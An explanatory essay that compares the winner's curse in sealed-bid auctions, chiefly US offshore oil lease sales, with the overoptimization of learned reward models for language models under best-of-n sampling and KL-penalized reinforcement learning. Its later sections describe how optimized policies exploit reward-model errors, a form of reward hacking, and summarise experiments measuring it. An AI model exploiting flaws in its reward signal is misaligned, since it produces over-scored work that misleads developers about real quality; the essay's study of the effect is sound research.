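# Winner's Curse Corrections in Auctions and the Overoptimization of Learned Rewards

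## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A winner's curse correction is an adjustment a bidder makes to an uncertain estimate of an object's worth, because the bidder will mostly win when that estimate is too high. Oil companies bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico were among the first to need one. People who build language models now have a related problem. They use a second model to score the first model's answers, then either keep the answers with the best scores or train the first model to produce more like them. The top answers rank highest partly because of errors in their scores. Economists have studied the bidders' problem for more than fifty years, often with data from real sales, so people who build language models could benefit from knowing which of the bidders' remedies carry over.

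### Sealed bids and common values

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each buyer submits one bid without seeing anyone else's, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays their bid. *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004) gives the sale of mineral rights on government land as an example. A lower bid leaves more profit if it wins but is less likely to win, a trade-off described in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003). So even a buyer who knows exactly what the object is worth has a reason to bid less than that.

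Buyers often do not know what an object is worth. Economists distinguish two pure cases. With private values, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and other people's opinions don't affect that value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) uses the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. With common values, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much when bidding. The Academy's example is a raw diamond that several dealers want to cut and resell. The resale value is the same whoever buys the stone, but each dealer has examined it separately and formed a different private, noisy estimate, called the dealer's signal.

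Klemperer distinguishes the cases by asking whether a bidder would change their estimate on learning a rival's signal. The diamond dealer would, but the dinner guest would not. Most real sales mix the two, and the winner's curse comes from the part of the value that is common to all bidders. In the sale of a gas field, for example, the amount of gas is the same for every bidder, while the cost of extracting it depends on each company's technology.

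Winning a common-value auction is evidence that the winner's estimate was too high. Before the sale, a careful dealer's estimate of a stone's value is as likely to be too low as too high. If everyone's bids rise with their estimates, the dealer who wins learns that every rival's estimate was lower. Had the rivals shown their estimates beforehand, the dealer would have averaged them in and arrived at a lower figure. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains rational bidding by distinguishing the object's expected value given what the bidder knows before the sale from its expected value given that knowledge and the fact of having won. A bidder should use only the second, since a losing bid costs nothing. Robert Wilson, who built the first mathematical models of common-value auctions in the 1960s, showed that rational bidders therefore bid below their best estimate, a practice called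 bid shading, and that they shade their bids more when they are less certain.

### A lease worth $20 million

Suppose a drilling lease is worth $20 million to whichever company gets it. Each company's geologists make an unbiased estimate of that value, meaning that the average over many such estimates is $20 million. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million and are independent across companies.

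If four companies estimate the value of the lease, the highest estimate averages about $30.3 million; with sixteen companies, it averages about $37.7 million. This happens even when no geologist has made an identifiable mistake. The averages follow from the normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a chapter of an introductory economics textbook, tabulates the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* estimates exceeds the true value.

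| Number of estimates | Excess of the highest, in standard deviations | Average highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $20.0 million |
| 2 | 0.56 | $25.6 million |
| 4 | 1.03 | $30.3 million |
| 16 | 1.77 | $37.7 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | $45.1 million |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $52.4 million |

The overstatement is the average amount by which the selected estimate exceeds the true value. It grows with the number of companies, quickly at first and then slowly. Going from 4 companies to 16 adds $7.4 million, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about the same amount. The overstatement is also proportional to the standard deviation, so geologists who were twice as accurate would halve it. The highest estimate is almost certain to be too high, because it is too low only if all the estimates are, which happens one time in 16 with four companies and one time in 65,536 with sixteen.

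Suppose every company bids 80% of its estimate, which may seem prudent. For a lease worth $20 million, the winner pays $24.2 million on average when four companies bid and $30.2 million when sixteen do.

The textbook's correction is to subtract the overstatement. With four bidders, each takes $10.3 million off its estimate. This leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, and the winner's adjusted figure averages $20 million. A company that bids its adjusted figure only breaks even, so it has to bid lower to make money. To use the rule, a bidder has to know how many rivals there are and how large the errors run. The rule also assumes that bidders have no prior idea of what leases tend to be worth. A company that knew most leases in the area were worth about $10 million should lower an estimate of $35 million by more than the table's figure. The errors also have to be independent. If all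 sixteen companies relied on the same faulty seismic survey, subtracting the table's figure would not correct the part of the error they share.

### Two uses of one term

The term "winner's curse" first appeared in a 1971 article by Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, according to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine. *On Competitive Bidding* reproduces a passage in which they argued that even a company whose estimates are right on average will find them too high on the tracts it wins.

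Since then, people have used the term for two different things, and Kagel complains about it. Many theorists mean the statistical effect, the gap between what a bidder would naively expect the object to be worth and what it is worth on average given a win. In this sense, even a bidder who allows for the gap perfectly is subject to a winner's curse. Experimental economists such as Kagel mean the failure to allow for it, as in "you win, you lose money, and you curse." Thaler also distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who makes a smaller profit than expected. Work on language models often uses the statistical sense. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term for the selection of over-scored responses, which involves no bidding.

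From here on, "winner's curse" means the loss a winner suffers by not allowing for the fact that winning implies a high estimate. "Overstatement" still means the statistical gap. In the lease example with four companies, the overstatement is $10.3 million however they bid. The winner's curse is $4.2 million if they all bid 80% of their estimates, and zero if they all bid far enough below them. The distinction matters because the overstatement follows from arithmetic, whereas bidders who are all rational never suffer the winner's curse. Economists have disagreed over whether the evidence shows that real oil companies suffered it.

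The same arithmetic applies without rival bidders or a price. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options, takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest. On average the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, the same as for the highest of three bidders. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the top estimate then belongs to the best option more often. With true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best of the three 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. (The original paper gave 0.22 for that case, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes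 to an error in their simulation.) The optimizer's curse is closer than the winner's curse to what happens with language models.

### Scores for a language model's answers

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. The reference policy is the model before any selection or further training.

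Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, so developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the answers. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. In the standard version, the difference between two responses' scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the first to the second. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if the first response scores one point higher.

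That score is the proxy reward. The true reward, which many papers call the gold reward, is the quality that the score is meant to represent. In the setup of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), nobody observes the true reward, and developers fit the proxy to a limited number of comparisons, so the proxy will contain errors. Some are like the geologists' errors and come from too few comparisons or from annotators who disagree. Others are systematic. If the annotators tended to favour long answers, the scores will favour them too.

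Best-of-*n* sampling is the simpler of the two main ways to use a reward model. It draws *n* responses from the reference policy, scores each one, and returns the response with the highest score. Because the policy does not change, *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes the method as a way of using more computation at inference time. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Developers can also train the model on the winning responses. Lambert reserves the name rejection sampling for that, though other authors use it interchangeably with best-of-*n* sampling.

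Sixteen responses with sixteen scores are much like sixteen companies with sixteen estimates, except that the responses really do vary in quality. The highest-scoring response is therefore partly better and partly over-scored. If true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average score is real and half is error. A proper comparison also has to account for other differences, such as who competes and who bears the loss.

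The second way is to train the policy. The model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, over many rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximizes

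average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the reference policy. It is calculated by drawing responses from the new policy, dividing each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. If the two policies are identical, the KL divergence is zero. If the reference policy gave two answers with equal probability and the new policy always gives the first, it is log 2, or about 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). β sets how strongly movement is penalized, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it started. Some researchers instead set a limit on the KL divergence and maximize the proxy reward within it.

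*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e raised to the power of (proxy reward ÷ β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, a response that scores half a point too high becomes about 148 times as likely as it should be, relative to accurately scored responses. So a trained policy also favours responses that the reward model overrates, even though no one generates *n* candidates and picks one.

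### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL divergence too. The returned responses follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, even though the weights are the same. The usual formula is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which gives 0.64 for *n* = 4, 1.84 for *n* = 16 and 5.91 for *n* = 1,000. The derivation is short. Rank all possible responses by score and give each a position between 0 and 1, so that a single draw from the reference policy lands anywhere on that scale with equal probability. The highest of *n* draws lands at position *u* with density *n* × *u* to the power *n* − 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*, and the average of log *u* for the highest of *n* draws is −1/*n*. The quality of the reward model appears nowhere in this. The formula measures how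 hard the selection pushes, and a useless reward model would give the same number as an excellent one.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound on the KL divergence, and that the true value can be far lower. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer scores higher. With *n* = 4, the lower-scoring answer is selected only if all four draws produce it, which happens one time in 16. The true KL divergence is then 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. As *n* grows, the formula's value rises without limit, but the true value never exceeds log 2, the divergence of a policy that always gives the better answer.

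The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the *n* draws are unlikely to contain a duplicate. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. Long free-form answers are usually improbable enough for moderate *n*, but answers to yes-or-no questions are not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of generative models, including those with continuous outputs.

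*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses KL divergence to put both methods on one scale. Overoptimization is the stage at which further optimization still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. This is worse than overstatement alone. An inflated estimate doesn't change the lease a bidder buys, but an engineer who selects too hard on a faulty score can end up with worse responses than milder selection would have given.

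The bidder and the engineer both have to choose using estimates they cannot make perfect. They need to find ways to adjust the estimates, or change how they use them, so that picking the highest one does less harm.

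## Did oil companies overpay for offshore leases?

To correct an estimate, a bidder has to know how wrong such estimates usually are, which requires comparing past estimates with outcomes. Most auctions don't allow this comparison because nobody learns what the object was worth. The US government's sales of offshore drilling rights are an exception. Since 1954 the government has leased tracts of seabed, typically about 5,000 acres each, by first-price sealed-bid auction. It announces every bid, including the losing ones, and keeps records of the wells on each tract and the oil and gas they produced. Decades later, economists can use these records to estimate what each winner's lease was worth.

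Before a sale, companies could make seismic surveys of a tract but not drill on it. The winner paid its bid at once and later gave the government a sixth of any revenue as a royalty. Most of the leases were for wildcat tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled. The rest were for drainage tracts, next to a known deposit, where a company that held the neighbouring lease knew more than its rivals.

### Poor returns in the Gulf of Mexico

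In their 1971 article, Capen, Clapp and Campbell claimed that companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases "year after year", as Kagel quotes them. They put the industry's return in the Gulf since 1950 below what a local credit union would have paid. AAPG Explorer reports that their own employer, Atlantic Refining, won virtually everything it bid on at one Gulf sale in the early 1960s and was short of money for a couple of years afterwards.

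Overstatement alone does not prove that returns were low. Mead, Sorensen and colleagues (1980) estimated returns in *Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sales*, a study for the US Geological Survey. (OCS stands for Outer Continental Shelf, the seabed under federal control.) For 1,223 leases that the government sold in the Gulf between 1954 and 1969, they added up recorded production through 1978, forecast the rest, and estimated the costs. They then calculated the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the income from the leases is worth what the leases cost.

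Oil companies earned 11.43% a year before tax on the leases. US manufacturing companies earned 19.81% on their shareholders' capital over roughly the same period. About 62% of the leases never produced anything, and another 15% produced too little to cover their costs, so profits from the remaining 23% had to cover the losses on the rest.

Oil companies enjoyed favourable tax rules at the time, so a comparison before tax may be unfair. Mead, Sorensen and colleagues repeated the calculation after tax in *Additional Studies of Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Sales* (1980). The leases returned 9.02% and manufacturing 11.52%, which narrows the gap from more than eight percentage points to two and a half. Mead and colleagues warned that the comparison is only broadly valid, because the manufacturing figures come from company accounts and the lease figures from estimated cash flows.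 Leases are probably also riskier, which would call for a higher return.

Whether the companies overpaid depends heavily on the return they should have expected. At a discount rate of 20%, Mead and colleagues found that the average lease lost $1.57 million. With perfect foresight, companies would have bid about $658,000 on average instead of $2.23 million. At a discount rate of 10%, the government collected about three quarters of what the leases were worth after costs, and the companies kept the rest as profit.

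Older leases offer a comparison that does not depend on manufacturing. Louisiana sold 271 offshore leases in 1945–48, before the federal government took over that seabed. These leases drew an average of 1.4 bids each and returned 18.98% before tax. In the first federal sales off Louisiana, in 1954 and 1955, the average rose to 3.68 bids per lease and the return fell to 7.84%. The difference in returns came mostly from what companies paid for the leases. With the winning bids excluded, the old leases returned 19.50% and the 1,223 later ones 19.10%.

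That still doesn't prove the companies made a mistake. More rivals push prices up even when every bidder knows what the lease is worth, and economists expect competition to bring an unusually high return down to a normal one. The companies overpaid only if their bids pushed the return below normal, and there is no consensus on exactly what a normal return was.

### Tracts won and tracts bid on

A better test compares the tracts a company won with all the tracts it bid on. *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, 1987) does this for 1,056 wildcat tracts and 144 drainage tracts off Louisiana and Texas that the government leased between 1954 and 1969.

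They first estimated what each tract was worth, starting with its recorded production through 1980. If a tract was still producing then, they assumed that output would fall by 25% a year from its peak and stop 15 years after the peak. They valued the output at the price in the year of the sale, adjusted for inflation, even though prices rose steeply after 1973. Real oil prices had hardly moved between 1950 and 1973, so bidders probably expected them to stay flat. They wanted to judge the bids by what the companies could reasonably have expected, without counting profits from an oil embargo as evidence of good bidding.

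They then discounted the revenue at 5% a year and subtracted the royalty and the cost of drilling and equipping the wells, which they took from an industry survey according to each well's location, depth and year. A tract that nobody drilled counted as worth zero. The net return on a tract was therefore

net return = ⅚ × revenue − drilling costs − winning bid,

with everything discounted to the date of the sale. They did not subtract taxes, overheads, or the cost of surveying tracts and preparing bids.

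Companies made an average net return of $1.63 million per tract won, in 1972 dollars. If each company had won every tract it bid on, at the price it bid, the average would have been $3.76 million. Companies judged tracts well enough to make money, but they made less than half as much per tract on the ones they won because a company was more likely to win a tract when it had been too optimistic about it.

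The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a tract with eight bids counts eight times in the second average but only once in the first, and tracts that attracted many bids tended to be more valuable. Still, the same pattern appears for most firms individually, as the following selection shows.

| Firm | Tracts won | Net return per tract won ($ million) | Net return per tract had it won every bid ($ million) | Best multiple of its actual bids |
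|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 164 | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.85 |
| Standard Oil of California | 125 | 1.57 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| Forest | 57 | −0.17 | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Texaco | 44 | −8.50 | −1.18 | 0.15 |
| Tenneco | 38 | 4.90 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Phillips | 33 | −2.76 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| All bidders | 1,200 | 1.63 | 3.76 | – |

Texaco stands out for losing $374 million on the 44 tracts it won alone or with small partners. It would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on. The tracts were worth something on average before subtracting the bids, but Texaco thought they were worth far more than they were. Its estimates would have been too high even without selection, which made the problem worse.

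### What if a firm had bid less?

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau multiplied all of a firm's bids by the same factor, left its rivals' bids unchanged, and worked out which tracts the firm would have won and what it would have earned. They tried factors between 0 and 2 in steps of 0.05 and recorded the most profitable one for each firm.

Suppose a firm won two tracts. It bid $6 million for the first, which was worth $5 million, and the next bid was $2 million. It bid $4 million for the second, which was worth $10 million, and the next bid was $3 million. The firm lost $1 million on the first and made $6 million on the second, for a total profit of $5 million. If it had multiplied both bids by 0.8, it would still have won both tracts and made $7 million. If it had multiplied them by 0.5, it would have lost the second tract and made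 only $2 million. Lower bids save money on every tract the firm still wins, but if it cuts its bids too far, it loses profitable tracts.

For 12 of the 18 firms and groups of firms, the best factor by which to multiply all their bids was below one. It would have been about one if every firm had bid a fixed fraction of its estimate and chosen the best fraction given how the others bid. In some cases the gain from using the best factor was small. Shell's was 0.85, which would have raised its total net return only from $533 million to $557 million. Standard Oil of California would have raised its total from $196 million to $358 million by bidding 30% of what it did. Phillips could not have made a profit with any factor and would have done best not to bid.

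The winner typically bid about twice as much as the runner-up, so a firm could have cut its bids deeply and still won many of the same tracts. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau concluded that some firms may have systematically overvalued tracts or not allowed enough for the winner's curse. They also considered whether firms bid high because they disliked the risk of losing a tract. Risk aversion can raise bids when bidders know what an object is worth to them. But more than half of the wildcat tracts turned out to be worth nothing or less, so bidding lower may well have been the cautious choice for an oil company.

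The best factors are somewhat suspect because they were chosen in hindsight. Picking the most profitable of about forty factors and measuring its profit on the same outcomes is an example of the optimizer's curse, so the measured profit is higher than the firm could have expected from adopting that factor. The best factor also depends on luck. A few rich tracts paid for all the others, so a firm that happened to miss them will look as if it should have bid less. In some cases, the outcome on one or two tracts noticeably changed the best factor. This objection is weaker for a firm like Standard Oil of California, which won 125 tracts.

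### Losses on tracts with many bids

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau sorted the wildcat tracts by the number of bids and found that net returns fell as the number rose. Tracts with seven or more bids had negative net returns, although they were quite valuable. This pattern would appear if bidders ignored how much the highest estimate tends to overstate a tract's value, an error that grows with the number of estimates.

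But the same pattern would appear if bidders corrected properly for the overstatement but did not know how many rivals they had. If companies usually face three rivals, each will subtract $10.3 million from its estimate of the $20 million lease, which is the right correction for four bidders. If four bid, the winner's adjusted estimate is right on average. If sixteen bid, the highest estimate averages $37.7 million, so the winner values the lease at $27.4 million after the correction. If only one bids, it values the lease at $9.7 million on average and gets a bargain. The companies can be right on average across all their auctions, yet an economist who sorts the auctions by number of bidders will find losses where there were many and large profits where there were few.

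Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found this explanation more plausible than a failure to understand the problem. They could not settle the question with their data, because the number of bids is a poor measure of competition. It excludes companies that surveyed a tract and did not bid because their estimates were low, and the winner lacks the information in those estimates. The number of bids also depends on the estimates, since more companies bid when more of them are optimistic.

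### Counting the firms that might have bid

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, reexamined the question using 1,260 wildcat tracts from nine sales between 1954 and 1970, with production records through 1991. They valued tracts much as the earlier study had. The average tract was worth $10.5 million after costs and royalties, and the average winning bid was $6.2 million, leaving winners an average of $4.3 million per tract in 1982 dollars, or very roughly $2 million in the 1972 dollars of the earlier study.

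They changed the measure of competition. They counted each of the twelve largest firms and consortia as a potential bidder on a tract if it had bid on that tract or on another one nearby. Companies employed scouts to watch which rivals were surveying an area, so they had a fair idea of this number, but they didn't know which tracts in the area their rivals had rejected. The typical tract had seven potential bidders but drew fewer than four bids, and even the 16 tracts on which all twelve were potential bidders averaged only 4.25 bids.

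With tracts sorted this way, the losses under heavy competition disappeared. Companies earned about the same amount per tract whether there were six or fewer potential bidders (501 tracts) or seven or more (752 tracts). If they had ignored the overstatement, they should have earned much less on the tracts with more potential bidders.

They also measured how much the selection of winners mattered. For each bid amount, they compared the average value of all tracts on which a large firm bid that amount with the average value of those it won, weighting both averages so that a tract with many bids counted only once. If firms' estimates were right on average before the sale, the difference is the overstatement. At a bid of $1 million, it was about $2 million on the less competitive tracts and about $5 million on the more competitive ones. Averaged over all bids, it was $2.73 million (standard error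 $1.18 million) on the less competitive tracts and $6.13 million (standard error $1.61 million) on the more competitive ones, or 107% and 75% of the average winning bid in each group. A firm that ignored the effect could easily have turned a profitable tract into a loss.

On the whole, the firms did not ignore the winner's curse. At every level of bid, the tracts that large firms won were worth more on average than the firms paid. Texaco was again an exception, as its bids were higher on average than the tracts were worth, whether or not it won them. The Texaco result is hardly independent evidence, though, because the two studies cover mostly the same sales.

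A firm can make money and still bid too much, so Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter also tested whether bids were as profitable as they could have been. Suppose a firm bids $2 million and considers adding a dollar. If it was going to win anyway, the extra dollar is wasted. If its strongest rival had bid the same amount, the extra dollar wins the tract. At the best bid these two effects balance, which means that

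value of the tract in a tie = bid + *G* ÷ *g*,

where *G* is the probability that all rival bids are lower and *g* is the probability density of the highest rival bid at that amount. If *G* is 60% and there is a 2% chance that the highest rival bid falls in any given $100,000 interval near $2 million, then *G* ÷ *g* is $3 million. The tract should therefore be worth $5 million in a tie. Economists can calculate the right-hand side from the bids alone. They can then look at tracts on which a firm and its strongest rival both bid about $2 million, and see whether these really turned out to be worth $5 million on average.

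On the more competitive tracts, the values implied by the bids matched the tracts' actual values over the middle of the range of bids, with some disagreement below $500,000 and above $10 million. On the less competitive tracts, they matched only for bids near $1 million. Tracts that drew higher bids were worth clearly less than the bids implied, so the firms had overestimated them. The firms still made money on those tracts, but they would have made more by bidding less.

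A model of naive bidders did not fit either group of tracts. These bidders correctly judge their chance of winning but ignore what winning implies about a tract's value. They therefore bid as if the tracts they win with a $2 million bid were worth as much, on average, as all the tracts on which they bid $2 million. The model's failure to fit is the most direct evidence that oil companies, as a group, took into account what winning implies about a tract's value.

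None of these tests is conclusive. Bidders knew things about each tract that the economists didn't, and averaging over those differences can make the two sides of the equation disagree even if everyone bids perfectly. The analysis also assumes that a tract was worth the same to every firm. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter defended this assumption by comparing costs with bids. An exploratory well cost roughly $1 million and a seismic survey less than that, while the highest bid averaged more than $6 million and the second highest about $3 million. Such a gap between bids could come from different opinions about whether there was any oil, but hardly from differences in firms' drilling costs.

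### Which explanation fits

The losses on tracts with seven or more bids are compatible with the healthy returns on tracts with seven or more potential bidders. Companies could roughly estimate the number of potential bidders beforehand, but they learned the number of bids only when the government opened the envelopes. Bidders who allow for what they know will do about equally well however many potential bidders there are. When tracts are grouped by the number of bids, even these bidders will do badly in some groups. Both studies also found overbidding. Most firms in the 1987 experiment would have gained from lower bids, and in the 2003 tests bids were too high on the less competitive tracts. Most companies seem to have understood the problem, but some of them corrected too little.

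Bad luck could explain Forest's poor results more easily than Texaco's. Across the 1,260 tracts, the value after costs and royalties had a standard deviation of $40.9 million in 1982 dollars, or around $20 million in 1972 dollars. If tracts were independent, the average over Forest's 57 tracts would have a standard error of about $2.6 million. Forest earned $1.8 million per tract less than the industry average, which is less than one standard error, and Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau thought it had probably just been unlucky. Texaco fell about $10 million per tract short, more than three standard errors. Because deposits come in clusters, a firm's average varies more by chance than this calculation assumes, but Texaco would still have needed remarkably bad luck to do so poorly.

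Assumptions about prices affect the overall level of returns more than they affect comparisons between tracts. Both studies by Hendricks and his co-authors used the price at the time of the sale, so the companies' actual profits on tracts that kept producing after 1973 were higher than the calculated ones. Mead and colleagues included the later price rises and still found a low return. Raising their forecast of future prices by half would have increased the return only from 11.43% to 12.96%, because most leases had stopped producing or never started, and the extra income would have arrived late.

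They suggested that bidders may have been counting on price rises that did not happen in the 1950s and 1960s. If so, all the companies made the same mistake, like the sixteen that relied on one faulty survey. Their figures give this some support. Leases with five or more bids returned 10.00%, but even those with a single bid returned only 13.37%, far below the manufacturing figure. Selection could also be part of the reason for the low single-bid return, since rivals may have looked at some of those tracts and passed, but it seems unlikely to be the whole reason.

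Some costs were left out of the profit estimate, and including them would lower it. Each company spent several hundred thousand dollars surveying a tract and preparing a bid, even if it lost, so the winners' profits had to cover the losers' expenses for the industry to break even. If seven companies each spent $500,000 on a tract, that would take $3.5 million of the $4.3 million average profit. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter could not rule out that these costs used up all of it. Companies would then have earned about 5% a year after inflation, which is the discount rate already used in the estimate. That is a poor return for the risk of drilling dry holes offshore, and it makes the complaint about low returns easier to believe. It doesn't mean that the bidders were naive, because companies keep entering a market until the expected profit is gone.

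Economists have also been suspicious of the complaint because, as Kagel notes, warning an industry about the winner's curse is a convenient way to get rivals to bid less. According to AAPG Explorer, the head of research at Capen's company recognized publication as "legalized collusion", since all the companies would gain at the government's expense if everyone lowered their bids. However, a motive for complaining does not make the complaint false, and an article from 1971 cannot have shaped bids from the 1950s and 1960s. If companies had already been holding their bids down together, many of them could have gained by bidding more, but the rescaling experiment mostly found the opposite.

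The evidence most strongly supports a large overstatement that most bidders at least partly anticipated. There is also good evidence of a winner's curse at Texaco and on some of the less competitive tracts. Whether the industry as a whole overpaid depends on what return it should have expected, which the lease records do not show.

### Takeovers and baseball players

Kagel traces a similar claim about corporate takeovers to Roll (1986) and one about baseball to Cassing and Douglas (1980). When a takeover target's shares trade on a stock exchange, potential bidders who value it below the market price never bid, so only the optimists take part. The economist John Morgan points out in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* that a company's share price tends to fall when it announces that it has won a bidding war.

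A fall in the buyer's share price after a takeover bid is weaker evidence of overpayment than a dry well on an oil lease. The share price reflects what investors think of the deal that day, and they may be reacting to other news about the buyer, such as how it plans to finance the purchase. The target may also be worth more to one buyer than to another, for instance if their factories fit together, so a high bid doesn't necessarily come from an overestimate. After the merger, the target's earnings are combined with the buyer's in its accounts, and nobody can see how the target would have done under the losing bidder.

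Baseball's free agents are players whose contracts have ended and who can sign with any team. A player's future performance is largely a common value that every team has to guess. But a team that lacks a good pitcher gains more from signing one than a team that has three, and an owner may knowingly overpay for a chance at a title. There is usually no public list of losing offers, so economists cannot compare the players a team signed with all those it tried to sign. They can look up how well a player did afterwards, but they still have to estimate how much money his performance brought in.

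## How overoptimization of a reward model is measured

To detect overoptimization, an engineer has to plot true reward against optimization strength and see whether the curve turns down. An oil company can find out what a lease is worth by drilling it, but nobody observes the true reward of most of what language models write, such as essays or advice. Human ratings could supply the points on the curve, but they are noisy and expensive. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons, so a curve with ten points at that precision takes 25,000. Measuring how the curve depends on the reward model takes many such curves.

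### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense of collecting human preferences. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, called it the gold reward model, and treated its score as the true reward. A policy then wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which response counted as preferred. Of 100,000 comparisons, they kept 10,000 for testing and used up to 90,000 to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as the optimization got stronger.

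Like a real reward model, each proxy is trained on a limited number of comparisons, without the gold scores behind them. But the experimenter can easily look up the gold score of any response, which is treated as the truth. Gao and his co-authors shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With *n* = 10 and a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-*n* sampling returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With *n* = 100 it returned an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With *n* = 30,000 it returned a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score can vary erratically with *n* on a single prompt, but averaged over many prompts it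 rose smoothly and then fell. The example also shows that the gold model can misjudge riddles, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score well. Both use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-*n* sampling: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*)

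The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. Roughly, *a* measures the initial gain per unit of distance from the reference policy, and *b* measures how fast that gain erodes. The best-of-*n* formula was chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000 and still held when tested up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances.

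Suppose that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-*n* sampling. (These values are invented.) The curve is flat where *a* − 2*bd* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 draws. The height of the peak is *a*²/4*b* = 1. (A caption in the paper gives *a*/2*b* as the maximum gold score, but that is the peak's position.)

| *n* | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
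|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, sixteen draws already give 90% of the possible gain, and going far past the peak costs a third of it.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, which is zero when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, then log *d* = 2 at the peak, so *d* = 7.39, the KL divergence is about 55, and the height is *b* × *d* = 1.48. The decline after the peak is also gentler than for best-of-*n*. Whatever the constants, doubling *d* from its value at the peak removes the whole gain in the best-of-*n* formula, but 61% of the gain remains in the reinforcement learning formula.

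The invented constants reflect a real difference between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that with reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked at a much higher KL divergence than with best-of-*n* sampling, and then fell more slowly as KL divergence increased. A KL divergence of 10 may therefore be far too much for best-of-*n* sampling and too little for reinforcement learning. The methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

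### Bigger reward models and more labels

With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and declined more slowly. In reinforcement learning, *a* was almost the same for proxies of every size, and only *b* shrank as the proxies grew. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

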